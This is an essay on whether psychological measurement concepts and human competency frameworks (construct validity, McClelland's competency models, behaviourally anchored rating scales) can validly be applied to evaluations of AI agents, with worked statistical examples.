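# What Evaluations of AI Agents Measure, and Whether Human Competency Frameworks Apply to Them

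## Constructs, competencies and validity: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's booking system. Developers test agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. They often describe the scores using terms that employers and psychologists have long applied to people, such as "planning", "communication" and "conscientiousness". Psychologists learned early that a test named after an attribute may not measure it, and they developed concepts for judging whether it does.

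In an agent test, the harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Every score applies to a model in a particular harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and result.

For example, an airline customer might ask an AI agent to move them to a later flight. The agent looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, offers two flights, waits for the customer to choose and changes the ticket. A program then compares the airline's database with the correct end state, and the agent passes because the two match.

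One could conclude from this pass that the agent rebooked the flight, that it can plan, or that it is conscientious. The database shows whether the agent rebooked the flight, as long as the program checks the right fields. The claim that it can plan is broader, because it implies that the agent would also cope with a trip that involves a hotel, a budget and a connecting train. That claim needs evidence that the agent didn't just try each tool in turn until something worked. Conscientiousness is a broader claim still, and one pass is almost no evidence for it, because it concerns what the agent tends to do over months and across kinds of work, including times when skipping the fare rules would produce the same database.

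People overinterpret published results in the same way. Reuel's talk on AI testing, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, includes the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic reported as scoring 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented the score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. A user might draw very different conclusions from it, such as that the model can write a research paper or help with school homework. Reuel doubts that multiple-choice questions from three sciences can support even Anthropic's claim.

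### Performance, competencies, traits and constructs

*Working Hard and Working Smart*, by Klehe and Anderson, defines job performance as the behaviour that matters to an organisation's goals, such as rebooking the flight. A competency is a named attribute or pattern of behaviour that supposedly underlies effective performance in a job. The word causes much confusion because it covers both behaviour an observer can see ("checks the fare rules before offering a flight") and attributes an observer has to infer ("planning"). Behaviourally anchored rating scales, which mark each point with a concrete example of behaviour, are one attempt to narrow the gap between the two. A trait is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way over time and across situations.

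Planning ability and conscientiousness are both constructs, which are attributes that people cannot observe directly and infer from behaviour instead. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that attributing a construct to people involves claiming that they will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some probability. A test can therefore check the claim that an agent can plan only if the claim specifies X and Y.

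### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. If ten agents take the rebooking test twice and their ranking is very different the second time, the test has low reliability, and its scores can't support any interpretation. High reliability isn't enough to show that an interpretation is valid, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

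Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care a lot about something that a block test predicts. A researcher could correlate agents' test scores with the share of real customers whose problem each agent solves after deployment. A strong correlation would make the test useful to the airline regardless of what it measures.

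Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with invented data. Suppose a test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but calling the test a measure of proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The researcher then finds that the test correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results make it unlikely that the test measures ambition and more plausible that it measures anxiety.

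This reasoning depends on a theory of what anxiety should and should not be associated with. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that tie a construct to observations and to other constructs. People who accept different networks cannot share a validation. If one laboratory defines planning as writing out steps before acting, and another defines it as reaching the goal without wasted moves, the same evidence may support a planning test's validity under the first definition and count against it under the second.

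They also advise against simply calling a test valid, since validity comes in degrees and one can sometimes put bounds on it. For example, if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity.

Another of their suggestions, to examine how the test-taker arrives at the answer, suits agents especially well. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are bad at mathematics. Studying how people reach their answers takes an observer, but an agent's trajectory is already available for every attempt.

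Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out a procedure for using correlations to assess validity. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates every score with every other. The evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant when measures of supposedly different traits can be told apart. For example, a measure of honesty should correlate more strongly with another measure of honesty than with a measure of courtesy, ideally even when the second honesty measure uses a different method and the courtesy measure uses the same one. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be the same for every method.

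Real data often fail to meet these requirements. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured four traits in schoolchildren, using both the children's ratings of one another and a word-association test. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, not far below the reliability of either (.82 and .80). The ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The children's ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each classmate, largely regardless of which trait they were rating. Either set of scores, seen alone, might have been mistaken for a measure of four separate traits.

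Every test score therefore reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, and the method can have the larger effect. The same problem can arise in agent evaluation when one LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's work against a written rubric) reads a trajectory and rates both planning and communication. If the two ratings are correlated, the cause may be the agents or the judge. Running the same judge again would only test its consistency. Separating the two causes requires a second method, such as human raters or a check on the end state.

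### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think the emphasis on correlations is a mistake. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score instead of collecting correlations with other attributes. On this view, a rebooking test measures planning ability only if agents have that ability and having more of it causes them to pass more often.

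Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this asks too much of a language model. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and have not found one for reasoning in general. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, partly because running dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on the same model is easier than getting the same people to sit dozens of tests. Freiesleben also complains that benchmark designers have largely ignored validity standards. A review of 445 benchmarks, discussed later with the agent benchmarks, examines this problem at length.

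Freiesleben grants that coherent correlations don't prove a cause, and maintains that if a cause exists, correlations of the right kind should follow from it. That seems right, but it doesn't solve Campbell and Fiske's problem, because benchmarks that share a harness and a judge could correlate strongly for reasons unrelated to reasoning or planning. Borsboom and colleagues' advice to study the process is worth taking even for someone who rejects their definition. Trajectories make part of that advice easy to follow, but they record what the agent did and wrote, which may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

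### Signs and samples

A test can be a sign or a sample. A sign indicates an underlying attribute that should matter for the job, as an intelligence test for pilots does. A sample is a piece of the job itself, such as an hour in a flight simulator. In 1968, the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell complained about the habit of using tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways", in a passage quoted in the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991). They wanted samples of how people characteristically behave, because they held that past performance is the best predictor of future performance.

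The rebooking task is a sample of the work the agent would do. An airline that wants an agent to rebook flights, and has a few hundred representative requests to test it on, arguably doesn't need constructs. *A trial studying approach to predict college achievement* makes a similar argument about university admissions, that one doesn't need traits if one can reliably sample the behaviour of interest. The drawback is that it is hard to know exactly which attributes the score reflects. Good samples tend to mix many attributes, as *Admission testing for higher education* notes, because the real task mixes them too. Passing the rebooking task, for example, takes reading, tool use, planning and politeness.

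So a sample supports predictions about more of the same work. If the airline wants to know how the agent would handle baggage claims or a strike, which the sample doesn't cover, it needs some idea of what enabled the agent to do the first task. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counsellors, who have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has measured a correlation between test scores and behaviour. Many of the problems with agent benchmarks start when developers collect a sample of tasks and report the results as a sign of a broader ability.

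### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do, from typical performance, which is what they will do. Maximum performance occurs when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Typical performance occurs when people are hardly aware of any evaluation, have no special instruction to do their best, and work over a long period. These are the ends of a continuum. Psychologists usually attribute the difference to motivation, which is high for nearly everyone during a short test but varies a lot in everyday work.

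Klehe and Anderson tested that explanation on 138 students who spent an hour and a half on the dull task of looking up product prices on two retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students put in more effort, and their performance correlated more strongly with knowledge and skill and less with the amount and direction of effort. A short, closely watched test therefore indicates ability fairly well but diligence poorly.

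The distinction between maximum and typical performance is useful whether or not agents have anything like motivation. Operators control several things that could make an agent behave differently in tests than in everyday use, such as the time limit, the number of attempts and how clearly the instructions state the goal. Benchmark tasks are usually short and explicit and end in a score, so they measure something close to maximum performance. They provide much stronger evidence that an agent can plan than that it is conscientious. Judging conscientiousness would call for trajectories from long stretches of ordinary work.

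### A simple model of passing and failing

Tasks differ in difficulty, so a raw pass rate depends on which tasks the tester happened to choose. Item-response models deal with this by estimating the test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty on a common scale. The simplest one, the Rasch model, is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The probability of a pass depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and it is 0.5 when the two are equal. Suppose an agent has ability 1. On a simple date change with difficulty −1, the gap is 2 and the agent passes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If the request involves three passengers, a voucher and a restrictive fare, and has difficulty 2, the gap is −1 and the probability falls to about 0.27.

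*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden published a year before their paper on validity, compares two interpretations of the 0.27 probability. It could mean that this particular test-taker would pass 27 times in 100 attempts, or that 27% of all test-takers at that level of ability would always pass and the rest would always fail. Testing which is right would require repeated attempts with no memory of earlier ones. This is impossible with people, who remember items they have seen, but an experimenter can do it with an agent by starting every attempt from the same blank state.

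### Differences between test-takers and the make-up of one

The larger argument in that paper is that a model fitted to many people's scores on any ability test describes how those people differ, though it is easy to mistake it for a description of what goes on inside each of them. Einstein may outscore his neighbour John on an IQ test because he is more intelligent than John. But when Einstein continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he goes through perception, working memory, a few discarded guesses and a sudden insight, and intelligence is not one of the steps.

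A good fit across people also does not imply that each person has the same structure. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which some individuals had one underlying dimension, others two, and so on, yet a model with only one or two dimensions fitted the group very well. Similarly, a single ability score may rank fifty agents neatly without corresponding to any component they share.

Weinberger objected to this position, arguing that a latent variable, the unobserved quantity in such a model, can be a cause only if it acts within the individual. Borsboom (2015) replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* Whoever is right, researchers who want to learn how one agent works should still study that agent, running it many times while changing one thing at a time.

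### Measurement invariance

Comparing people and agents on a test also requires measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if it relates to its construct in the same way in both, so that members of either group with equal ability have the same chance of passing each item. In the Rasch model, this means that each item has the same difficulty parameter in both groups.

Suppose the rebooking test includes an item with a seat map shown as a picture, and the item has difficulty 0 for human clerks and 3 for agents that read images badly. If a clerk and an agent both have ability 1, the clerk would pass the item with a probability of about 0.73 and the agent with a probability of about 0.12. The agent's lower score would reflect its trouble reading images, but someone comparing totals would attribute it to planning. The bias can also favor models. Freiesleben points out that training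 data may contain many published psychological test items, in which case a model can recall answers that a person would have to work out.

Researchers can look for such items by matching people and agents who do equally well on the rest of the test and checking whether one group fails a particular item more often. This check would not detect a problem if the training data contained the whole test, because every item would be easier for the model by a similar amount.

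## Competency models for jobs: from the US Foreign Service to clinical AI

A competency model lists the competencies that supposedly matter for a job. *A Critical Review of the Literature and Practice of Competency Modelling* (Megahed, 2018) traces the first one to the early 1970s, when the US Department of State was unhappy with how it chose junior diplomats. Its tests of academic aptitude and knowledge did not predict who would be effective, and they screened out too many minority candidates. David McClelland, a Harvard psychologist, and his colleagues at McBer and Company, a small consulting firm, developed the model.

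### The case against intelligence tests

In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"*, McClelland (1973) argued that aptitude tests predict school grades because schools set similar exercises, and that neither the tests nor the grades predict much else. As a check, he took eight straight-A students and eight who had barely passed, all from a 1940s class at Wesleyan University, and looked up what they were doing fifteen to eighteen years later. He could not tell the two lists of careers apart.

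Sixteen people are too few to prove anything, and much more evidence linked intelligence test scores to job proficiency. Ghiselli's review of 50 years of research had found a correlation of .23 between the two across all types of jobs. McClelland objected that Ghiselli did not say how each study measured proficiency, and guessed that many relied on supervisors' opinions. Supervisors may favour workers with the right accent, manners and connections, and the upbringing that provides these also raises test scores.

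McClelland illustrated the role of class with data on sixth-grade pupils in an American town. Of the pupils with high IQs and low social status, 23% later went to college, compared with 18% of those with low IQs and high status. He concluded that class predicted college-going about as well as ability did. Class clearly mattered, but IQ scores weren't just a stand-in for it, because college-going also differed greatly by IQ within each class. Among high-status pupils, 71% of those with high IQs went to college, compared with 18% of those with low IQs. Among low-status pupils, the figures were 23% and 5%.

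McClelland's alternative started with "criterion sampling", which means testing people on the work itself. To find out whether someone can drive, an examiner should give them a driving test. To select police officers, a psychologist should follow some around, list what they do and test applicants on a sample from the list. Wernimont and Campbell had expressed the same preference for samples over signs five years earlier.

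He saw that this could produce thousands of tiny tests. One training project had identified more than 50 separate skills for an apprentice woodworker, such as measuring angles and sharpening tools. So he wanted to test competencies that are useful in many jobs as well, such as communication, patience and setting moderate goals. He also wanted tests that leave people free to decide what to do, because what people can do, such as how much beer they can drink, is a poor guide to what they actually do. His group's Airlines Scheduling Test, for example, asks people to get a passenger from one city to another with the least time, energy, money and discomfort. Several routes work but one is clearly the most efficient, so the score depends partly on whether the test-taker keeps looking after finding a route that works.

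McClelland said that he was brainstorming these ideas and that his goal was "not to present hard evidence that my proposals are better".

### From outstanding performers to a list of competencies

The method McBer developed starts with people who do the job well. *Identifying Competencies with Behavioral-Event Interviews* (McClelland, 1998) describes how it works for executives. Judges who know the work first name the outstanding performers, generally the top 5% to 10%, because people agree more readily on who is outstanding than on why. The comparison group, which McClelland calls "typical", generally comes from the next 11% to 25%, so its members are still well above average.

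An interviewer then asks each person to describe six episodes at work, three positive and three negative, including what they said, thought, felt and did. Coders search the transcripts for characteristics that appear more often, or in a more developed form, in the outstanding group. Neither the interviewers nor the coders know which group each person belongs to. The researchers then refine the definition of each competency to better distinguish the two groups, and add the competency to a standard dictionary if it distinguishes them in several samples.

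Each competency also has a description of its levels. For "Impact and Influence", a person scores low for taking a single action to persuade someone, higher for taking two or more, and higher still for complex strategies such as assembling a political coalition. (Behaviourally anchored rating scales, covered in the next section, also describe levels.) Well-trained coders agree 74% to 80% of the time. Interview length hardly correlates with the scores, so talkative people don't gain an advantage.

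Spencer and Spencer's handbook *Competence at Work* (1993) lists three competencies from the Foreign Service study: sensitivity to people from other cultures, positive expectations of others, and speed in learning political networks. The State Department still looks for something like the first. According to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2022), the qualities the department seeks in candidates include "cultural adaptability", which means working and communicating well with people of other cultures, values and political beliefs.

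If researchers keep redefining a competency until it separates two small groups, some of the separation will be due to chance. The median comparison in McClelland's 1998 data involved 12 people, and his threshold for a difference was p < .10. A coder who compares two identical groups on 22 competencies at that threshold should expect about two false positives, but across 26 organisations the real groups differed in level on a median of eight. Impact and Influence was more frequent in the outstanding group in 67% of 64 comparisons, and Flexibility in 26%, against the 10% expected by chance. These are the competencies that most often distinguished the groups, so their figures probably overstate the method's success a little, and none of them distinguished the groups everywhere.

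The choice of the outstanding group is a more serious problem. In 1973, McClelland warned psychologists not to rely on supervisors' judgements of which police officers were better. He cited a Chicago study in which black officers rated highly by their superiors also scored high on a scale of deference, while white officers showed no such pattern. A consultant who starts with people nominated as outstanding could easily include deference in the model as a competency. Blind coding wouldn't help, because the bias enters when the judges pick the names. The interviews also sample people's accounts of their work, whereas McClelland had recommended sampling performance directly, as a driving test does.

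### What every worker can do

McBer's method includes a competency in the model only if outstanding performers show more of it than typical ones. Suppose every airline clerk understands that "next Friday's flight" and "the flight on the 14th" can be the same booking. The method would leave that ability out of a model for clerks, even though nobody could do the job without it. Megahed distinguishes "threshold" competencies, which all employees need, from "differentiating" competencies, which superior performers have and average performers lack. Comparing executives within the top quarter is a way to find differentiating competencies, but it may miss much of what separates adequate managers from bad ones.

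Leaving out the abilities that most adults share does little harm when an employer is assessing human applicants, because the employer can take those abilities for granted. That assumption isn't safe for an AI agent, which might write an excellent apology to a customer and then forget the flight that the customer chose three messages earlier. A rating form copied from a human competency model would have no entry for that failure. Borsboom and colleagues' argument about Einstein applies here, because the attributes that explain why one person outperforms another are not the same as the attributes either of them needs to do the task.

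Job analysis is a better starting point in this respect because it begins with the job. An analyst lists the tasks, then the knowledge, skills and abilities those tasks require, whether or not workers differ in them. The Foreign Service has used this approach too. *Foreign Service Job Analysis Report USIA* (Boldt, Oltman and Rosenfeld, 1992) describes the jobs of officers in grades three through six at the State Department, the US Information Agency and the Foreign Commercial Service. Competency modellers often see their work as an extension of job analysis. An article in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2025), for example, describes competencies as knowledge, skills and abilities with a predefined standard of performance.

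The US Department of Labor publishes descriptions of this kind for hundreds of occupations in its O*NET database. The database's list of 52 abilities comes from the psychologist Edwin Fleishman. Raters use his ability-requirement scales to judge how much of each ability a job demands, with example tasks marking points on each scale. For written comprehension, understanding highway signs is low on the scale, understanding an apartment lease is in the middle, and understanding a manual for repairing missile guidance systems is high. Because raters score the job and not the workers, they can record that it requires near vision or understanding speech even if every worker has enough of both.

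O*NET would therefore include some, but not all, of what a competency model misses. Fleishman drew his list of abilities largely from research on how people differ, so it may omit an ability that every adult has. Job analysts also describe what work requires of people, so they have little reason to list remembering a customer's choice for five minutes, even though a machine may fail to do it.

Generic competency lists have problems even for human jobs. Megahed reports several cautions from Spencer and Spencer, whose dictionary covers the 21 most common competencies. Between 2% and more than 20% of a job's requirements may be unique to that job, and the dictionary suits managers and salespeople much better than preschool teachers or creative scientists. A higher level of a competency also isn't always better. Someone who assembles a political coalition to get a printer fixed shows a high level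 of Impact and Influence, but probably isn't a better employee for it.

### Do competencies predict performance?

*A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* (Barrett and Depinet, 1991) reviewed the evidence for McClelland's main claims, including that intelligence tests don't predict success at work and that competencies would predict it better. It found only limited support for them.

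The original Foreign Service data also give McClelland little support. *New Concepts of Intelligence* (2003), a critique of competency measures as evidence for hiring decisions, reproduces figures from an unpublished 1973 report by McClelland and his colleague Dailey. Officers' job performance correlated at .32 with a test of knowledge about the United States, but at only .11 with a test of empathy that asked people to interpret nonverbal cues.

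The empathy test was also very unreliable (.20, compared with .70 for the knowledge test), which would lower its correlation with anything. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the test's reliability gives a rough estimate of what a perfectly reliable version would achieve. The empathy test's correlation rises from .11 to about .25 (.11/√.20) and the knowledge test's from .32 to about .38 (.32/√.70), so the conventional knowledge test still does better. This result concerns one poor test of one competency and doesn't show that the competencies coded from interviews were useless.

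McClelland answered his critics in 1994 and again in the 1998 paper. He cited research on students at an excellent liberal arts college. Their scores on the Scholastic Assessment Test had no positive relationship with later success in law, medicine, business or teaching, but competencies they acquired at college did predict it. However, students who get into such a college mostly have high scores, which makes it hard to predict anything from the remaining differences. He also cited dozens of studies by McBer and similar firms, many of them unpublished.

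McClelland's strongest evidence came from a food and beverage company he called Tastyfood, where he could use annual bonuses instead of nominations. His first attempt failed because each regression formula combining the competencies worked in only one of two groups of executives. The first formula correlated with bonuses at .52 in one group but only .24 in the other, which was not statistically significant. A new formula for the second group correlated at .58 there but only .08 in the first.

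McClelland then replaced the formula with a rule based on cut-offs, or "tipping points". To qualify, an executive had to reach the cut-off on at least one competency involving individual initiative, at least one involving organisational skill, and at least six of twelve overall. In the sample he used to devise the rule, all 12 executives who qualified received a bonus in the top third, compared with 29% of the 17 who didn't. The rule was less accurate in a new sample but still separated the groups well, with 65% of the 17 who qualified receiving a top-third bonus, compared with 20% of the 25 who didn't.

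For an employer, the fairest test of the rule is whether it predicts how new recruits will do. Of 44 newly hired executives, 47% of those who had qualified when they were hired later received a top-third bonus, compared with 22% of those who hadn't. McClelland reports this difference as significant at .05 in the expected direction, but a two-sided test on the same counts would not reach that level. Tastyfood also reported that 2 of 32 executives hired with the new system had left by March 1996, whereas 17 of 35 hired the old way in 1992 had left by the end of 1994. The company had not assigned people to the two systems at random, and it gave executives feedback on their competencies, so the drop in turnover could have several causes. The data came from McBer and Tastyfood, which both had an interest in the programme's success.

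### Agreement among the people who build the models

Many organisations skip the interviews and ask experts which competencies a job needs. McClelland compared the two approaches for a group of sales managers. The interviews had identified ten competencies that set the outstanding managers apart. The experts named seven of them and added two that the interviews did not support. They were worse at judging how much of each competency the job required, and got the critical level right for three of the seven.

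Lievens, Sanchez and De Corte studied this kind of judgement in *Easing the Inferential Leap in Competency Modeling* (2004). Inexperienced raters agreed poorly about which competencies a job required, and their ratings hardly distinguished one job from another. Job experts in a real organisation did better. In a third study, experts agreed more and distinguished the jobs better when the researchers combined the competency exercise with information about the tasks. This is a good reason to do at least some job analysis first. "Communication" sounds relevant to any job, and a rater who doesn't know the tasks has little reason to leave it out.

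### How competencies compare with other selection methods

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) estimates an average criterion validity, or correlation with job performance, of .31 for cognitive ability tests, .33 for work samples and .42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules. An influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter put these figures at .51, .54 and .51.

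The estimates fell because of a statistical correction. An employer can compare test scores with performance only among the people it hired. If it hired them partly on the test, their scores vary less than the applicants' did, and the correlation comes out too low. Researchers adjust it upwards with the formula

r(applicants) = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among employees. With r = .25, a u of 1.5 gives an adjusted correlation of .36, whereas a u of 1.1 gives .27. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much, particularly for studies that tested existing employees whom nobody had hired on the basis of that test.

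In these results, ability tests predict performance, contrary to McClelland's more sweeping statements, but less well than his critics had reason to believe in 1991. Structured interviews predict it best, which is encouraging for a method that relies on careful interviews. But the .42 describes interviews that employers used to select people, so it is not evidence for any particular list of competencies. Work samples are not much better predictors than ability tests, despite McClelland's confidence in them. Most of the underlying studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, so his complaint about accent, manners and connections still applies.

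These figures describe differences among human applicants for human jobs. They give no reason to expect that a structured interview or a test of general ability would predict a language model's job performance equally well.

### Clinical AI: billions of competencies

Two proposals from 2026 apply the idea of competence to AI systems. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) defines a clinical competency as a position on eight dimensions, together called the Clinical AI Skill-Mix. Five describe the clinical work: the patient's condition, the phase of care, the care setting, the provider's role and the task. The other three describe how the AI relates to human reasoning: how much authority it has, whom it interacts with, and which layer of reasoning it engages.

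For example, an AI system might help an emergency physician diagnose a heart attack by pointing out a pattern on an electrocardiogram. A system that reads the same trace and summons the surgical team on its own authority would occupy a different position, as would one that explains the trace to the patient. The framework is useful for specifying these differences. It would stop a developer from claiming that a system is "competent in cardiology" because it passed one test in one hospital. It is closer in spirit to job analysis than to McBer's method, since it describes the work but not what separates good performers from average ones.

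The more ambitious claim is that the dimensions combine into billions of distinct competencies, and that validation in one provides "minimal evidence" about another. Eight dimensions with fifteen values each would give 15⁸ combinations, or about 2.6 billion, but a large number of combinations doesn't imply that evidence from one is of little use for another. Flights, fares, dates and languages also combine into billions of different rebooking requests, but an agent that has handled a few hundred varied ones correctly will probably handle many of the rest. Finding out whether competence carries over from one combination to another requires measurement.

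Safavi-Naini and colleagues call the claim a structural implication in their abstract and their central hypothesis in the introduction. "Hypothesis" is more accurate, because the abstract reports no experiment that scores a system on the eight dimensions or compares its results across positions. The introduction does cite research in which fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance on outside data, but the average drop in the area under the curve (the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it) was only 8%. A model that scored .90 on its original data would score about .83 on outside data. That is a good reason to test again in each new hospital, but it suggests that the first test provided quite a lot of evidence.

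### Psychological competence

In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) focus on systems that people use as advisers, tutors, coaches or companions. They define psychological competence as a system's ability to support a user's thinking, emotional interpretation and decisions in ways that suit the user, the context and the purpose of the conversation. They think evaluators should examine the interaction as well as the model, because a response can be accurate and still leave the user worse off.

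They give the example of a user who describes a conflict with another person. One system accepts the user's assumption that the other person meant harm and recommends confronting them. The other acknowledges how the user feels, keeps several explanations open and leaves the decision to the user. The proposal counts the second response as more competent on five domains:

- context sensitivity, or reading the user's state and situation correctly
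- emotional responsiveness
- social cognition, which concerns the signals that lead users to trust the system or treat it as an authority
- behavioural influence, or whether the system supports the user's own judgement when it steers them
- developmental sensitivity, or adjusting to children, older adults and other users who may be more vulnerable

Economides and colleagues suggest measuring these with LLM judges before deployment, panels of human experts during it, and questionnaires that track users over a longer period. Their paper is explicitly conceptual, with no new dataset or validation data. They treat ratings of a conversation as a proxy for outcomes in real users until researchers have studied those outcomes.

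Unlike McBer's competencies, the five domains include abilities that an employer would take for granted in most adults, such as noticing that the other person is a child. The definition combines what a system does with what happens to the user afterwards. The same reply might calm one person and irritate another, so it is unclear whether the system was competent in both cases or only the first. An evaluator could avoid this problem by rating the reply and measuring the outcome separately, and could then check whether the ratings predict the outcomes.

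It is also unclear whether the five domains are separate competencies. Economides and colleagues say that failures of context sensitivity can cause problems in all the other domains, so even perfect measures of the five should correlate. The ratings might also correlate because an LLM judge scores every domain from its general impression of a reply, as with Campbell and Fiske's schoolchildren. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could write pairs of replies that differ in only one domain, such as two equally warm replies, one more domineering than the other, and check whether the judge changes only that domain's rating.

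## Behaviourally anchored rating scales: the nursing scales of 1963 and their successors

Employers who rate staff on several competencies face the same two problems as someone using an LLM judge. The ratings may mostly reflect one general impression, and two raters may mean different things by the same word. Employers have still found it hard to do without ratings. *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity* (Finley, 1975) cites work from the 1960s in which subjective measures of job performance outnumbered objective ones by at least two to one. The objective measures often weren't much better. A manager's salary, for example, is a number, but it depends on a superior's decision and on things the manager can't control.

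Psychologists therefore tried to improve the rating form. When head nurses score conscientiousness from 1 to 7 with no further guidance, one may think of tidy records and another of staying late with a frightened patient. In *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed marking points on each scale with examples of what a nurse at that level would do. Head nurses supplied the examples and checked them. These were the first behaviourally anchored rating scales, or BARS.

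### How Smith and Kendall built the scales

The procedure works as follows:

1. People who know the job name and define the dimensions. For nurses, these included knowledge and judgement, and skill in human relationships.
2. They write critical incidents, which are short descriptions of something a worker did that was notably effective or ineffective.
3. A second group receives the incidents without being told which dimension each one illustrates, and sorts them into the dimensions. Smith and Kendall called this retranslation, because translators check their work in a similar way, by having someone else translate the text back.
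4. Judges rate how effective the behaviour in each incident is.
5. The researchers drop incidents on which the judges disagree, about either the dimension or the effectiveness.
6. They print the remaining incidents beside a vertical line, each at the height of its average effectiveness rating.

Smith and Kendall worded the anchors as things a nurse "could be expected to" do. A head nurse can therefore use an anchor about an angry relative to rate a nurse who has never met one, by inferring from similar behaviour what that nurse would probably do.

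The judges agreed well on many of the incidents, and Smith and Kendall reported scale reliabilities above .97. These figures describe how consistently judges placed the incidents on the scales, and not how accurately head nurses rated real nurses. They are also less impressive than they look, because averaging over many judges removes most of the disagreement. If any two judges' ratings correlate at r, the average of n judges has a reliability of

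nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 judges and a modest r of .6, this is already about .97.

An invented example shows how researchers decide whether to keep an incident. Twenty judges read that a nurse could be expected to take a shouting relative aside and explain the delay. Seventeen (85%) sort this incident under skill in human relationships, the dimension it was written for. On a seven-point effectiveness scale, five judges give it a 5, ten give it a 6 and five give it a 7. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the researchers keep the incident and place it at 6 on the printed scale.

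A second incident describes a nurse who could be expected to take over a patient from an overworked colleague. Nine of the twenty judges (45%) sort it under human relationships, six under organisational ability and five under conscientiousness. The researchers drop it, even if all twenty consider the behaviour excellent. They would also drop an incident that everyone sorted correctly if half the judges rated it 2 and half rated it 6, because its average of 4 would put it at a point on the scale where no judge thought it belonged.

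Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) described the usual cut-offs in their review, *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*. Researchers generally kept an incident only if a minimum share of judges, set between 50% and 80%, sorted it into the intended dimension. They also commonly limited the standard deviation of its effectiveness ratings to 1.5 on a seven-point scale. The first incident above would pass under the strictest cut-offs, and the second would fail under the most lenient. Some studies would keep an incident that 12 of the 20 judges (60%) sorted correctly, and others would drop it.

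Retranslation is a good test of whether people understand the definitions and can tell them apart, but it can't show that the dimensions vary independently among nurses. Judges might sort every card about knowledge and every card about organisation correctly even if the nurses who are good at one are always good at the other. The procedure also favours incidents that make the dimensions look distinct. Helping an overworked colleague, for example, is useful but is left off the form because it involves several qualities at once.

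### Taking the dimensions from naval officers

Smith and Kendall's method starts with a list of dimensions, and flaws in that list would affect every later step. *The Development of an Integrated Performance Category System for Supervisory Jobs* (Hedge, Borman and colleagues, 2004) describes a more systematic way to draw up the list. The US Navy wanted one appraisal system for all its supervisors. Headquarters had produced earlier systems with little input from the fleet, and the new one was supposed to reflect how experienced officers thought about good and bad supervision.

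Fifty-five officers each recalled at least five very effective and five less effective officers they had known, and wrote down what distinguished them. This technique comes from the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people understand others through their own categories, built up from experience. The officers described 529 behaviours, which the researchers edited down to 126 by merging repetitions and splitting statements that covered more than one thing.

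Another 23 officers sorted the 126 behaviours into piles by similarity. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers computed the share of officers who had put both in the same pile, so a pair that 8 of the 23 put together scored .35. They then checked whether the two behaviours had similar scores with all the others. Principal components analysis, a statistical procedure that groups items with similar patterns, gave eight dimensions. The researchers later added a ninth, "Mission Accomplishment", because participants thought it important enough to stand alone.

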